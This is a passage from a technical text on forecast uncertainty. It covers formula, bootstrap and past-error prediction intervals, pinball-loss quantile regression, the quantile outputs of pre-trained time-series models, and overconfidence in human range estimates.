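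His most striking example is Draper's analysis of ten oil price models, all based on data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, and none of the intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty about the future under the selected model, which is usually the only part an analyst counts. An interval based on a fifth of the variance has about 45% of the proper width. If the full distribution were normal, a nominal 95% interval calculated this way would cover about 62% of outcomes.

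Uncertain inputs add variance in a similar way. Suppose sales fall by 3 units for each dollar added to a competitor's discount, and the forecast of that discount has a standard deviation of 10 dollars. The discount error alone then produces a sales error with a standard deviation of 30 units. If this error is independent of errors from other causes, which have a standard deviation of 40 units, the total standard deviation is √(40² + 30²) = 50 units, and the 80% interval should be 128 units wide instead of 103.

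A change in the process can make intervals either too narrow or too wide. If sales shift to a new level after the forecast, an interval around the old level may miss month after month. A past shift makes intervals too wide when the model treats it as ordinary variation. Suppose a firm models its sales as a random walk, and one of the past 60 monthly changes was a jump of 200 units. That jump raises the estimated standard deviation of the shocks from 40 to about 47 units. If no such jump recurs, the "80%" interval for next month will contain about 87% of outcomes.

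Formula intervals can therefore be too wide, although they are more often too narrow. Chatfield still generally prefers the normal formula because it is simple, as long as the forecaster states its assumptions. He argues that its worst failures come from sudden structural changes, which other methods are unlikely to handle either. His argument is less convincing for failures caused by non-normal shocks, estimated parameters or a poor choice of model, because a forecaster can do something about those.

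### Simulating future paths

Simulation replaces the algebra with a large number of possible futures. It works for models that have no convenient formula for $\sigma_h$, and the result need not be symmetric. The steps are:

1. Fit the model and compute its residuals, the differences between each month's sales and the model's one-month forecast.
2. Draw a shock for next month, either from an assumed distribution or at random from the residuals.
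3. Add the shock to the forecast for next month. Treat the result as if it were actual sales, forecast the following month from it, and add another shock. Continue to the last horizon.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, starting each path from the same latest sales.
5. Sort the simulated values at each horizon and read off the percentiles. With 10,000 paths, the 80% limits are roughly the 1,000th and 9,000th values.

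Simulating more paths reduces the random noise in the estimated quantiles but does not correct a bad model. If the true one-month distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 40, each limit of the 80% interval has a simulation error of about 7 units with 100 paths and less than 1 unit with 10,000.

Drawing from the residuals is called a residual bootstrap. It drops the assumption that shocks are normal but still requires them to be independent and similar to past ones. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos apply it in their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* to a random-walk forecast of the Dow Jones share index, which last stood at 3,830. For the next value, the normal formula gives a 95% interval of 3,787 to 3,873, and the bootstrap gives 3,781 to 3,871. The bootstrap interval extends further down than up because the residuals were slightly skewed.

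The difference is larger when shocks are strongly skewed. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, tested one-step 80% intervals on simulated series of 100 observations with exponentially distributed shocks, which have a long upper tail. The normal formula covered 88.9% of outcomes, with 0.5% below the interval and 10.6% above it. Their bootstrap covered 78.6%, with about 11% below and 10% above. The formula's lower limit was far too low, but its upper limit, which a firm would use to avoid running out of stock, was nearly right.

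A basic residual bootstrap still treats the estimated parameters as exact. If φ is estimated as 0.7 from 60 months of sales, its standard error is about 0.09, so values of 0.6 and 0.8 are both plausible. The long-run standard deviation is 50 units for the lower value and 67 for the higher one. Pascual and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by refitting the model before each simulated future:

1. Use the fitted model and randomly drawn residuals to generate an artificial sales history as long as the real one.
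2. Fit the model to the artificial history, which gives slightly different parameters.
3. Simulate future sales with the new parameters, starting from the latest real observations.
4. Repeat many times and take percentiles of all the simulated values.

The forecast should start from the real observations because the firm wants a forecast from its current position, not from the end of a simulated history. Some earlier methods did this by running the model backwards in time from the latest observations, but that is slower, and some models can't be run backwards.

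Refitting helps, but not as much as one might hope. In a test with normal shocks and a second-order autoregression, 80% intervals three steps ahead had the following coverage:

| Observations | Normal formula | Bootstrap with refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| 100 | 78.0% | 78.3% |

With 25 observations, refitting recovered only a third of the shortfall. It can even do worse than the formula when shocks are normal. In a different model, also with 25 observations, the formula's one-step 95% intervals covered 93.3% of outcomes and the bootstrap's covered 91.6%. One likely reason is that 25 residuals are too few to estimate the outer 2.5% of a distribution well, whereas the formula takes the tail from the normal curve.

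The artificial histories also come from the chosen model, so they can't show whether it is the wrong kind of model. Repeating the model selection on each history would show how unstable the choice is. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a university text, also describes a block bootstrap, which cuts the real data into short blocks and joins randomly chosen blocks into a new history. This preserves the links between neighbouring months within each block without relying on a fitted model, but it assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout.

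### Measuring past forecast errors

The remaining approach is to find out how wrong the forecasts would have been. The forecaster fits the method to an early stretch of data, say 30 months, and forecasts each of the next ten months. Comparing these forecasts with actual sales gives one error at each horizon. The forecaster then moves the 30-month window forward by one month and repeats the process until the data run out. Each horizon now has its own collection of errors, and the interval is

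$$\left[\hat{y}_{T+h} + Q_h(\alpha/2),\;\; \hat{y}_{T+h} + Q_h(1-\alpha/2)\right],$$

where $Q_h$ gives the quantiles of the h-month errors. If the 10th and 90th percentiles of the one-month errors are −70 and +45, for example, the 80% interval around a forecast of 500 is 430 to 545. It is off-centre because the method has tended to forecast too high.

These are out-of-sample errors, since each forecast uses only earlier data. They include the effects of estimated parameters, a poor model and systematic bias, and the forecaster doesn't have to separate them. The method also works for judgemental forecasts, which have no formula. Conformal methods, covered later, also build intervals from past errors.

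Williams and Goodman proposed this approach in 1971 and tested it on monthly counts of business telephone lines, but the repeated refitting was a heavy burden for the computers of the time. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, called it too tedious and suggested a shortcut. He fitted each model once and measured the spread of its errors at each horizon on the same data. He then multiplied that spread by a figure from the Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

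$$P\left(|Y-\mu| > k\sigma\right) \le \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

Setting 1/k² to 5% gives k = 4.47, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution. In the sales example, a 95% Chebyshev interval runs from 321 to 679, more than twice the width of the normal one.

Gardner tested this on 111 series from the M-competition, a forecasting contest. The Chebyshev 95% intervals contained 95.8% of later observations, while normal intervals based on the same error spreads contained 79.1%. The Chebyshev intervals came so close to 95% partly by luck, since their multiplier of 4.47 would cover more than 99.99% of outcomes if errors were normal and their spread correctly measured. Gardner explains that the wide multiplier made up for errors that were larger after the fitting period than during it. His intervals will be too wide when that gap is smaller, and they can still be too narrow when it is larger. For series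 with fewer than 20 fitted observations, they covered only 82.7%.

Out-of-sample errors deal with the gap directly. In the simulations by Lee and Scholtes, adding a constant bias of one standard deviation to the point forecast cut the coverage of one-step 80% formula intervals to 59.5%. Intervals from the percentiles of past errors still covered 78.2%. In the two cases of mistaken identity described earlier, ten steps ahead, they compare as follows:

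| True process | Fitted model | Formula | Past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, φ = 0.85 | Random walk | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| Random walk | Autoregression | 67.5% | 71.2% |

Intervals based on past errors avoided the worst results, but their coverage was still below 80%. When the model was correct and the shocks were normal, they did no better than the formula, with 73.0% coverage ten steps ahead compared with the formula's 74.0%.

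Estimating extreme quantiles requires many past errors. As with the weather ensembles, if every rank is equally likely, the next error has a probability of 1/(N+1) of falling below all N past ones. The smallest of 39 errors therefore marks the 2.5% quantile on average, and with fewer than 39, no past error is far enough out to mark it. Even with 39, the estimate is imprecise because it depends on one unusual month. If the errors are independent, the true probability of falling below the smallest of 39 is between 0.1% and 7.4% in 90% of samples. With 399 errors, the forecaster can use the tenth smallest, and the range narrows to about 1.4% to 3.9%. An 80% interval requires fewer errors, since the smallest of nine marks the 10% quantile on average, and the tenth smallest of 99 does so more reliably.

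Longer horizons make the shortage worse. A series of 120 months with a 30-month window yields 90 one-month errors but only 81 ten-month errors, and neighbouring ten-month errors share most of their shocks. Lee and Scholtes conclude that forecasts up to ten steps ahead generally need at least 120 observations. A shorter window leaves more errors to measure but gives less accurate forecasts, and windows of 20 to 30 observations worked well in their tests. They require a fixed window length because a growing window would mix early errors from poorly estimated models with later errors from better ones.

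Another weakness is that the percentiles describe an average over past conditions, so the firm would add the same margins in December as in June, even if December errors are much larger. *Robust Nonparametric Distribution Forecast with Backtest-Based Bootstrap and Adaptive Residual Selection* (Wang, Wang et al., 2022) addresses this by selecting past errors from situations similar to the one being forecast. The method can also express each error as a percentage of its forecast, so an error of 50 units on a forecast of 500 becomes 80 units on a forecast of 800. Its tests on past data can use estimated values instead of actual ones for inputs that will not be known in advance, such as a future price, so the measured errors include that uncertainty.

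Wang and colleagues tested the method on daily sales of 76 products, with four kinds of forecasting model. They measured the average gap between each quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes at or below it. Using percentage errors from past forecasts reduced this gap by 63% to 87% compared with a bootstrap of the models' fitted residuals. The largest reduction was for random forests, which can fit their training data so closely that their residuals are misleadingly small.

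### Which approach to use

| Approach | Main assumptions | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Correct model, normal shocks, known parameters | Enough to estimate the model, preferably 50 or more observations | Too narrow when the model is uncertain; wrong growth with horizon |
| Simulation | Correct model, independent shocks; refitting allows for estimated parameters | As for the formula, plus enough residuals for the tails if drawing from them | Repeats the errors of a wrong model |
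| Past errors | Future errors resemble past ones at the same horizon | About 120 observations for ten steps ahead, and far more for reliable 95% limits | Noisy tails; the same margins in calm and volatile periods |

A firm with 60 months of sales has little data for the last approach. With a 36-month window, it would have 24 one-month errors and 13 twelve-month errors. It could estimate rough 80% limits for next month from the one-month errors. For 95% limits it would need the 2.5% quantile, but the smallest of 24 errors only estimates the 4% quantile, so it would have to assume a distribution.

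Lee and Scholtes also test a compromise that suits this case. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of the out-of-sample errors at each horizon, then use the normal multiplier to build the interval. This requires fewer errors than using percentiles and still corrects for bias and overfitting. In their simulations with normal shocks, it usually came slightly closer to 80% coverage than percentiles did. With only 13 errors, the standard deviation at twelve months would be unreliable and might even be smaller than the one at eleven. Chatfield suggests averaging the standard deviations over neighbouring horizons to smooth out such irregularities.

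## Training a model to output quantiles

The methods so far start with a point forecast and then estimate how far wrong it could be. A forecaster can also train a model to output the 0.1 or 0.9 quantile directly. But nobody observes a quantile. When the month ends, the firm knows that it sold 530 units, but not what the 0.9 quantile was. Training therefore needs an error measure that uses only the forecast and the actual sales, and is smallest on average when the forecast is the right quantile.

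### The pinball loss

The pinball loss achieves this by giving different weights to misses above and below the forecast. For a level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, it is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.9, each unit by which sales exceed q adds 0.9, and each unit by which they fall short adds 0.1. That is the same nine-to-one ratio as in the newsvendor problem, where the best order was the 0.9 quantile. The general proof uses the same reasoning. If sales have a density f, the expected loss is

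$$L(q)=\tau\int_q^\infty (y-q)f(y)\,dy+(1-\tau)\int_{-\infty}^q (q-y)f(y)\,dy.$$

Raising q slightly shrinks the misses above it, which have probability 1 − F(q), and enlarges the misses below it, which have probability F(q). The slope of the expected loss is therefore

$$L'(q)=-\tau\,(1-F(q))+(1-\tau)\,F(q)=F(q)-\tau.$$

The slope is negative while F(q) is below τ and positive once F(q) is above it, so the expected loss is smallest where F(q) = τ. If F jumps past τ, as it can when sales come in whole units, the minimum is at the jump.

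With real data, the forecaster minimises the average loss over past outcomes. Suppose six months had sales of 440, 470, 490, 510, 530 and 580 units, and the forecaster wants a single 0.75 quantile for all of them. Two candidates are 500 and 530:

| Actual sales | Loss at q = 500 | Loss at q = 530 |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| 470 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 490 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| 510 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 530 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
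| 580 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| Total | 115.0 | 90.0 |

The higher candidate, 530, gives the lowest total loss of any value. Raising the forecast to 531 would reduce the loss by 0.75 for one month and increase it by 0.25 for each of the other five, a net increase of 0.5. Lowering it to 529 would reduce the loss by 0.25 for each of four months and increase it by 0.75 for each of the other two, also a net increase of 0.5.

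If the best month had brought in 780 units instead of 580, both totals would rise by 150 and the best forecast would still be 530, while the six-month average would rise from 503 to 537. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes this robustness to the pinball loss, which grows in proportion to the error, whereas squared error gives large errors disproportionate weight. The drawback is that a model trained at the 0.75 level doesn't estimate how far above the forecast the highest outcomes lie.

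### Quantile regression

At τ = 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so minimising it gives the median. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett extended this to other quantile levels in 1978 and used the loss to fit regression lines. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, present the loss as a basis for many later methods, which replace the straight line with a more flexible model.

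For a time series, the simplest version predicts a quantile of this month's sales from last month's:

$$\hat{Q}_\tau(Y_t \mid Y_{t-1}) = a_\tau + b_\tau Y_{t-1}.$$

The forecaster chooses $a_\tau$ and $b_\tau$ to minimise the total pinball loss over all past pairs of neighbouring months, and repeats the fit for each level. Suppose the fits for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give these lines, where y is last month's sales:

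| Level | Fitted line | Forecast after 400 | Forecast after 500 | Forecast after 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 149 + 0.6y | 389 | 449 | 509 |
| 0.5 | 150 + 0.7y | 430 | 500 | 570 |
| 0.9 | 151 + 0.8y | 471 | 551 | 631 |

After a month with 500 sales, the 80% interval is 449 to 551, as in the running example, which makes it 102 units wide. It is 82 units wide after a month with 400 sales and 122 units wide after one with 600. An ordinary autoregression whose shocks have constant variance would give the same width each time. Quantile regression doesn't assume any particular shape for the errors, and it lets the upper and lower limits respond differently to the same input.

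Fitting guarantees good coverage on the data used for the fit, so that coverage is not evidence that the lines are right. For example, 60 months of sales give 59 pairs of consecutive months. The best-fitting line for the 0.1 quantile always has at most five of these points below it and at least six on or below it, even if last month's sales don't help predict this month's.

To forecast further ahead, the forecaster can regress sales h months later on current sales, with a separate fit for each horizon. Three quantile levels and twelve horizons require 36 regressions. Fitting each horizon separately avoids working out how errors accumulate, but longer horizons leave fewer pairs for fitting, with only 48 at twelve months.

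### Boosted trees and neural networks

More flexible models use the same loss. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which sorts the data into a few groups using inputs such as the month or the price. For the 0.9 quantile, it works roughly as follows:

1. Start with the same forecast for every month, such as the 0.9 quantile of all past sales.
2. Label each past month 0.9 if sales were above its current forecast and −0.1 if they were below. These are the directions that reduce the pinball loss.
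3. Fit a small tree to the labels, so that it groups months whose forecasts are mostly too low or mostly too high.
4. Move each group's forecast a fraction of the way towards the value that would minimise the group's loss.
5. Repeat hundreds of times.

If December sales often exceed the current forecast, a tree can separate December from the other months and raise the upper limit only for December. Practitioners usually train one set of trees for each quantile level.

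A neural network can output all the quantiles together if its final layer is large enough. For H horizons and K levels it returns H × K numbers, and training minimises the average loss over all of them:

$$\frac{1}{HK}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_{\tau_k}\big(y_{T+h},\,\hat q_{h,k}\big).$$

The documentation of *tafsut univariate base*, a pre-trained forecasting model, shows a forecast of 128 time steps at nine quantile levels, or 1,152 numbers for one series. All the quantiles share the network's earlier layers, so patterns that help predict one level or horizon can also help predict the others.

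Networks learn by small adjustments in the direction that reduces the loss. Under squared error, a miss ten times as large pushes the forecast ten times as hard, but under the pinball loss the strength of the push doesn't depend on the size of the miss. For a 0.9 quantile, each outcome above the forecast pushes it up with strength 0.9 and each outcome below pushes it down with strength 0.1, so the pushes balance when 10% of outcomes are above. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes AdamW, the usual training algorithm, less effective, because it has to set the size of each step without information about the size of the misses. They replaced it with NorMuon for most of the network.

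A pre-trained model also has to learn from series of very different sizes. Without scaling, a product that sells 50,000 units a month would count far more in the loss than one that sells 500. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan, Joosen and colleagues, 2026) rescales each series using the mean and standard deviation of its past values, applies an increasing function that compresses extreme values, and computes the loss on the result. As with log sales, the quantiles keep their levels when the model converts them back to units.

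The proof above shows that training leads to the quantiles of a distribution. For a pre-trained model, Petralia and colleagues describe that distribution in Bayesian terms. The training series act as a prior, meaning a set of processes that the model treats as possible before it receives the firm's data. Given the firm's sales history, the ideal forecast is the quantile of what happened next across all training series with a similar history. If the training series are more erratic than the firm's sales, the intervals will tend to be too wide, and if they are more regular, too narrow.

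### When quantiles cross

Quantile crossing occurs when the forecast for a higher quantile lies below the forecast for a lower one. In the regression example, suppose the fitted line for the 0.8 quantile is 184 + 0.7y. After a month with 500 sales, the 0.8 quantile is 534, which is correctly below the 0.9 quantile of 551. But after a month with 300 sales, the 0.8 quantile is 394, which is above the 0.9 quantile of 391. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, though the crossing may be far from realistic sales figures.

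*A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) notes that crossed quantiles imply negative probabilities over part of the range, and considers this a fundamental failure for uses such as prediction intervals. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish two causes. The model may be adequate but have too little data, so that random errors put the estimates out of order, or its formula may be too simple, in which case the curves can cross however much data there is. For the second problem, they recommend giving the model a richer set of inputs.

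Their repair is to sort the forecasts. The smaller value, 391, becomes the 0.8 quantile, and the larger value, 394, becomes the 0.9 quantile. They prove that the sorted quantile curve is closer to the true one than the original was. The reason is easy to see with two levels. Let the true quantiles be a < b, and let the crossed estimates be x for the lower level and y for the higher, with x > y. Swapping them reduces the sum of squared errors by

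$$\big[(x-a)^2+(y-b)^2\big]-\big[(y-a)^2+(x-b)^2\big]=2(x-y)(b-a),$$

which is positive. If the true quantiles were 390 and 400, the sum would fall from 97 to 37. Sorting also reduces the total pinball loss, here by 0.3 whatever sales turn out to be. An alternative repair replaces crossed values with their average, 392.5 for both levels. In a numerical example based on earnings data, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that sorting worked significantly better than this kind of averaging.

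Sorting makes the output consistent, but it can hide a poor model. *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) warns that the absence of crossings after sorting does not show how badly the original quantiles were out of order. It recommends measuring how far sorting moved them. A shift of 3 units is harmless for most purposes, but a shift of 50 would suggest that the model has not learned the spread at all.

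A network can also be designed so that its quantiles can't cross. Petralia and colleagues' Timestral models output the median directly, then add positive steps to get the higher quantiles and subtract positive steps to get the lower ones. For the running example, the steps above the median would be about 10, 11, 13 and 18 units, which gives 510, 521, 534 and 551 for the 0.6 to 0.9 quantiles. The raw outputs for the steps can be any number, so the network passes them through the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the same function but starts from the lowest quantile and only adds steps. This design prevents crossing during training as well as afterwards. It can't make two quantiles exactly equal, but it can make the gap between them very small.

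Equal quantiles are common for products that often sell nothing, and in practice these are the products whose forecast quantiles cross. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3, a pre-trained model from Google, on simulated series from nine kinds of process, including intermittent demand with sales in only 30% of periods. The model's raw deciles (the 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 quantiles) crossed in 32% to 46% of forecast steps for intermittent demand and almost never for the other eight processes. A likely reason is that the true 0.1 to 0.7 quantiles are all zero, so even a tiny error can put the estimates out of order. If so, most of the crossings would be small, and sorting the quantiles would be enough to fix them.

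### Four kinds of output from pre-trained models

Not all pre-trained models output quantiles. Some, such as IBM's TTM, give only a point forecast, according to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026). *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the others into four groups by what the network produces:

| Output | Example models | Training loss | How to get an 80% interval |
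|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a density | Toto 1.0 (2025) | Negative log-likelihood | Calculate the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of the density, or estimate them from random draws |
| Probabilities over bins | TabPFN-TS (2025) | Cross-entropy | Add up the bins from the bottom until the total reaches 10%, then 90% |
| Quantiles | Chronos-2, TiRex and Moirai 2.0 (2025); Toto 2.0, TimesFM-3, Timestral and ci-proto (2026) | Pinball loss | Take the 0.1 and 0.9 outputs |
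| Sampled paths | Sundial (2025) | Flow matching | Take the 10th and 90th percentiles of the paths at each step |

A density model assumes a family of distributions and outputs the parameters of one member, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Toto 1.0 uses a mixture of Student t distributions, which can have heavier tails than a normal distribution or several peaks. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y), where p(y) is the density that the model assigned to the actual outcome, so it favours densities that are high where outcomes fall. Any quantile can be computed from the resulting distribution, including the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, but the far tails depend heavily on the assumed family.

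A bin model, which makes no such assumption, divides the range of values into intervals and assigns a probability to each. Suppose it puts 6.7% of the probability below 440 units and 9.2% between 440 and 460. The running total reaches 10% about 36% of the way through that bin, so the lower limit is 447 if the probability is spread evenly within the bin. The exact normal value is 449, and narrower bins would come closer. TabPFN-TS spreads the probability evenly within each bin. Chronos-T5, an earlier model from 2024, treats each bin as a token, like a word in a language model, and generates a forecast one token at a time. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct bin, is the same whether the rest of the probability is in neighbouring bins or distant ones.

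Sundial generates whole future paths using flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into realistic continuations of a series through a sequence of small changes. TimeDiT uses diffusion, in which the network learns to remove noise step by step. The forecaster must run either model many times to get an interval, but can also add up the months in each path to get a range for annual sales, which separate monthly quantiles can't provide.

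Direct quantiles have become the most common choice. The Chronos, Moirai and Toto families all began with bins or densities and later switched to quantiles. Khwaja and colleagues found that Toto's mixture of Student t distributions became numerically unstable in larger models, and that training broke down when predictions approached zero. Better calibration is a weaker reason to switch, because when *Beyond Accuracy* attached different outputs to the same networks, quantiles, Student t distributions and mixtures gave similar calibration, and only the normal distribution was clearly worse.

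The newest models follow the same trend. Google Research announced its model in *TimesFM-3* on August 31, 2026, and Mistral followed with *Introducing Timestral* (2026) on October 15. In November, *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) introduced ci-proto, which outputs nine deciles and sorts any that cross. Its largest version has lower average errors on the 100 tasks of the benchmark fev-bench than any other pre-trained model, including TimesFM-3 and Timestral.

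### The limits of a decile grid

Nine deciles give central intervals at the 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% levels. The 80% interval is the widest because there is no output below the 0.1 quantile or above the 0.9 quantile. Toto 2.0, TimesFM-3 and ci-proto all have this limit. Their standard output doesn't include a 95% interval, and a 50% interval requires interpolation between the 0.2 and 0.3 quantiles and between the 0.7 and 0.8 quantiles. If a lost sale costs a firm 19 times as much as an unsold unit, the best order quantity is the 0.95 quantile of demand, which these models don't provide.

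The deciles contain little information about the tails beyond them. Suppose one forecast is normal and another follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and both have an 80% interval of 449 to 551. Their corresponding deciles differ by at most about 3 units, but the 95% interval is 422 to 578 for the normal distribution and 400 to 600 for the Student t. A forecaster who extends the deciles outwards therefore has almost no basis in the model's output for choosing between such shapes. Training doesn't provide this information either, because the gradient of the pinball loss at 0.9 is the same for an outcome just above the forecast as for one far above it.

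Timestral outputs quantiles on a finer grid of 21 levels: 0.01, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, then 0.99. Its widest interval is 98%, and it gives a 90% interval directly. A 95% interval needs the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, which the model doesn't output, but the forecaster can interpolate them from neighboring levels instead of extrapolating into the tails.

### Forecasting beyond a single pass

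A network can forecast only a limited number of steps in one pass. If the limit is 64 and the user wants 256, the usual solution is to add the first 64 forecasts to the history as if they were observed values, forecast the next 64, and repeat. But each forecast is a distribution, and the history holds only one value per step. *Beyond Accuracy* describes three ways to choose that value.

The method that takes the least compute is to feed back the median, or sometimes the mean, as input for the next pass, as TimesFM 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt do. The model then treats the forecast as observed data, so the uncertainty restarts from zero with each pass. Suppose sales follow a random walk with a standard deviation of 40 units per month, and a model covers two months per pass. The correct 80% intervals for the next four months extend 51, 72, 89 and 103 units on either side of the median. Feeding back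 the median gives 51, 72, 51 and 72, so the interval narrows in month three when it should widen.

Moirai 2.0 branches by quantile instead. With nine levels, it works as follows:

1. Forecast nine quantiles for the first block of steps.
2. Make nine copies of the history and extend each with the forecasts for one quantile, so that one copy follows the 0.1 quantile throughout, another the 0.2 quantile, and so on.
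3. Run the model on each copy. This gives nine quantiles from each of nine copies, or 81 values at every step.
4. Take the nine deciles of those 81 values as the forecast for the new block, and use them to extend the nine copies again.

Without step 4, the number of copies would grow from 9 to 81 to 729. The method carries some uncertainty forward, but less than it should. In the random-walk example with one month per pass, the starting points for month two range only from 449 to 551, because no branch represents the outer 10% on either side. The 0.9 quantile of the 81 values is about 555, so the margin is about 55 units when it should be 72.5. Longer blocks add another distortion, because sales would rarely stay at their 0.9 quantile for 64 steps in a row.

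Toto 1.0 samples trajectories in the same way as the simulation of future paths described earlier, except that it draws the random values from the network's own forecast distributions. Unusually high or low draws carry over into later forecasts, so the margin in month two would be about 72.5 units if the model's distributions were correct. A model that outputs only deciles needs an additional rule to turn them into a distribution for sampling. *Beyond Accuracy* interpolates linearly between quantiles, but this doesn't determine the distribution beyond the outermost ones.

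The methods differ greatly in cost. The table assumes nine quantiles and 100 trajectories, and that all branches and trajectories share the first pass:

| Method | Passes for 256 steps, 64 per pass | 80% margin in month two of the random walk, one month per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Feed back the median | 4 | 51 |
| Branch by quantile | 28 | 55 |
| Sample 100 trajectories | 301 | about 72.5, plus sampling noise |

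In tests on real series, *Beyond Accuracy* found that trajectories were generally better calibrated than branching at the same pass length, and that both methods improved when each pass covered more steps.

Newer models mostly avoid the problem by covering more steps at once. Toto 2.0 learns to do this by training on series with long stretches hidden. Khwaja and colleagues found its single-pass forecasts generally stable up to about 768 steps on simulated signals. Timestral covers 1,024 steps in a pass. Both models can continue beyond their limits in blocks, but they feed back medians, which restarts the uncertainty as described above. A 1,024-step limit won't affect a firm forecasting monthly sales, since 1,024 months is 85 years, but an electricity company with readings every 15 minutes would reach it in less than 11 days.

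## Getting quantiles from people and language models, and combining forecasts

A statistical model needs relevant past data, and sometimes there is little or none. If the firm launches a product or a competitor closes, the sales manager may forecast next month's sales better than any model fitted to past sales. The manager can state quantiles directly, and so can a language model with access to recent news. Both tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

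### Asking a person for a range

One way to get an 80% interval from a manager is to ask for a range that the manager is 80% sure will contain next month's sales. Another is to ask separately for a low figure that sales have a 90% chance of exceeding and a high figure that they have a 90% chance of falling below. Both wordings describe the same central 80% interval. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared them in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asking people for numbers such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. Single ranges contained the right answer 39% of the time and pairs 57%, according to an essay co-written by Mandelkern.

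*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) summarises Soll and Klayman's explanation that people draw on more evidence when they have to produce two estimates. To name a high figure, the manager has to think about what could make sales high, such as a large order or a rival's shortage. To name a low figure, the manager has to think of different reasons.

Part of the remaining shortfall comes from inconsistent widths. Suppose the correct 80% range extends 51 units on either side of the forecast. If a manager makes half of the ranges half as wide as this and the rest 1.5 times as wide, the average width is correct, but the narrow ranges contain 48% of outcomes and the wide ones 95%, for an average of only 71%. Soll and Klayman found that the main cause was ranges that were too narrow for what people knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

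Giving a best guess first may make the range even narrower. A manager who starts from 500 and adjusts outwards can stop too soon, and psychologists have proposed such anchoring as one of several causes of narrow ranges. The evidence for anchoring is less direct than the evidence for asking separate questions, but asking for the best guess last takes no extra work.

It also helps to ask people how probable a given range is. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain. The same people later put the chance that their ranges were right at only around 50%. In two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability of a given range instead of producing a range for a given probability. If the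 manager gives 470 to 530 as an 80% range and later puts its probability at 55%, the second answer is probably better. Under a normal distribution, the 55% figure implies a standard deviation of about 40 units and an 80% interval of 449 to 551.

Answers at different levels can also contradict each other. Suppose the manager gives 470 to 530 at 80% and 465 to 535 at 95%. The two outer strips would then hold 15% of the probability in 10 units, or 1.5% per unit, while the 60 units between them would hold 80%, or about 1.3% per unit. A bell-shaped distribution has less probability per unit in its tails than in its middle, so at least one of the ranges must change.

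A reasonable procedure is therefore:

1. Define the quantity exactly, for example units shipped in March, excluding returns.
2. Ask for the figure that sales have only a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding, and for reasons why they might.
3. Ask separately for the figure that sales have only a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, again with reasons.
4. Ask for the median.
5. Later, ask for the probability that sales will fall between the two outer figures, and for a 50% range. Discuss any contradictions with the manager before issuing the interval.

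Haran developed a method that asks for probabilities instead of limits. The forecaster divides the whole range of possible values into bins, and the manager gives a probability for each. The percentiles are then calculated as they are for a bin model. In Haran's dissertation, this method reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it, but it takes longer than asking two questions.

### The finance chiefs' survey

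Well-worded questions don't guarantee good ranges, even from professionals. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed 40 quarterly surveys of US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each survey asked for the expected return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year, a figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The last two figures are the ends of a central 80% interval.

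About 36% of the executives' 13,346 one-year forecast ranges contained the actual return. The return was below the range in 30.5% of cases and above it in 33.2%, so the executives were not simply too optimistic. Coverage was 51% in quarters when option prices implied below-median volatility and 23% in the other quarters. Executives lowered the bottom of their range in turbulent times, but not by enough.

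The sample has far fewer independent observations than forecasts, because everyone in a survey was forecasting the same return and consecutive surveys covered overlapping years. Ten years of data contain only about ten separate one-year returns. Ben-David and colleagues allow for the overlap and calculate a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. Coverage is still more than five standard errors below 80%.

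The widths also show that the ranges were too narrow, without relying on those ten years. The executives' ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points, about a third of the 42.2 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of one-year returns from 1950 to 2011. If errors are normal and centred on zero, 36% coverage also implies ranges with 37% of the proper width. A sales manager whose ranges were too narrow by the same factor would give 481 to 519 instead of 449 to 551.

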